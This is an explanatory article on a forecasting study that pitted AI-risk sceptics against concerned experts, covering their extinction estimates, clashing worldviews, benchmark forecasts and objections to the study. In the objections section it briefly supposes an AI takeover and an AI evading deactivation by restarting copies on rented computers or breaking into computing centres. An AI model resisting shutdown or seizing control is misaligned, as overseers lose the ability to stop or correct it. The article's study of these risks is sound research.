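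Over a thousand years, the concerned participants put the total risk at about 40 per cent and the sceptics at about 30 per cent, which is close for groups that had differed by a factor of more than a hundred. But they may have had different disasters in mind. The median concerned participant gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.02 per cent. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4 per cent against 2 per cent, to a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI.

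### Different ideas of good evidence

The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that AI would kill everyone, because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought it was extraordinary to claim that people would survive alongside something much more intelligent, because many large animals died out after humans reached their continents.

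A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that both sides made their estimates by listing steps and multiplying the probabilities. Sceptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. If each list has four independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance, the sceptics' method gives a 6 per cent chance of extinction and the other method gives 94 per cent. Neither calculation shows which list is the right one to start from.

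Rosenberg and colleagues base this explanation mostly on what participants wrote, and say that a proper study of worldviews was beyond the project. The sceptics' answers to a question about alignment researchers support it, since seven of the nine who considered the question wouldn't change their forecasts whatever those researchers thought in 2030. If the groups had disagreed only about facts, each should have learned something from a change of mind on the other side.

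### How the early forecasts have fared

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

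| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four questions were far from independent, because faster progress in language models made all four outcomes more likely. If they had been independent, the results would favour the specialists by a factor of about 65. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the specialists more so. Over all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

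The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks is a good reason to distrust their forecasts of AI capabilities, but a weaker reason to adopt the specialists' view of extinction, because the sceptics in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI by 2100 and thought people would probably survive it.

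More answers are due in 2030. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9 per cent. The 2023 study's question about dangerous abilities stays open until 31 December 2030. METR or a similar group could settle it earlier by finding that AI has all three abilities, but a negative answer, which accounts for most of the expected convergence, can't come before the deadline. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel that repeatedly asks experts for AI forecasts.

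### Objections to the study

Some readers thought the study focused on the wrong disaster. Besides extinction, it counted only a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left a billion people alive and fairly prosperous wouldn't count. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong summary thought that extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction, and that the focus on extinction might be misleading.

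Rosenberg and colleagues had partly answered this by asking about an AI that kills more than 60 per cent of people within five years. The median concerned participant put the probability at 32 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 1 per cent. The gap is much smaller in relative terms but still very large, so the dispute isn't just about whether a few people would survive in remote places. The survey of bad outcomes is broader, but it doesn't directly cover a takeover that leaves most people alive and well.

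Ambiguous wording is a more serious problem. The same commenter asked whether AI would count as the main force shaping the future if people chose to follow its good advice, or gradually turned themselves into AIs. Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily think it bad if AI became the main force, so the gap between 2045 and 2450 is hard to interpret. Another reader asked what counted as evading deactivation. It might be enough for an AI to rent computers from several companies and restart itself when one copy stops, or the AI might have to break into secure computing centres, which would be much harder.

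The researchers acknowledge that people who expect AI to be dangerous may picture a worse event when they read a question, while sceptics picture one that only technically qualifies. They tried to fix this by rewriting the most promising questions and giving participants an hour for each, but the extra time sometimes changed the answers drastically. When concerned participants had ten minutes to consider AIs killing increasing numbers of people, their median forecast of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37 per cent. With an hour, it was 17 per cent, which is lower than their forecast without the killings.

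People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new policies to barely change their forecasts, but three of them later became less worried because policymakers had started to pay attention. Rosenberg and colleagues list this inconsistency among the study's limitations and note that there is little evidence on whether anyone makes accurate conditional forecasts.

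The study also can't show how opinion divides among experts in general, because the researchers chose people with extreme views and left out anyone in between. They kept the study small so that they could get many hours from each person, but this left them unable to rank most of the cruxes reliably. The abstract of the *Risk Analysis* version calls for tests with other experts and on other topics.

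### Adversarial collaboration in other sciences

Psychologists have used adversarial collaboration for decades, usually to design an experiment that both sides accept as fair. The Wharton School page describes one in which Shauna Bowes and colleagues, who held competing views, tested whether conservatives are more reluctant than liberals to change their beliefs in response to evidence. In a sample of 6,181 Americans, conservatives were only very slightly more rigid, and people with extreme views were also slightly more rigid in some tests. The team concluded that broad claims of a strong link were probably unwarranted. Researchers on AI catastrophe can't run a comparable experiment, so the Institute had to rely on forecasts.

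People seldom give up their theories, even when an experiment tests them. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34 per cent said they or their opponents had updated, 24 per cent said nobody had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Many in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Five complained that their opponents hadn't updated enough given the results, but nobody said the results had favoured their opponents.

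Most participants said the work was harder than an ordinary project but produced better research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those had reservations. These figures are probably too favourable, because Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Researchers who suspect their theory is wrong may also avoid taking part.

They advised choosing open-minded opponents and appointing a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, to avoid favouring either side. Arbiters also had to calm arguments and keep busy people working, and sometimes negotiated with each side separately.

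AI may be able to do some of the work of adversarial collaboration. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to help scientists who disagreed about how much members of minority groups stand out to other people.

Participants in Isch and colleagues' survey also recommended writing down predictions, and what each result would imply, before anyone sees the data. The 2023 study did this in unusual detail. When its questions close at the end of 2030, the researchers can compare each participant's new forecast with the one they promised to make.
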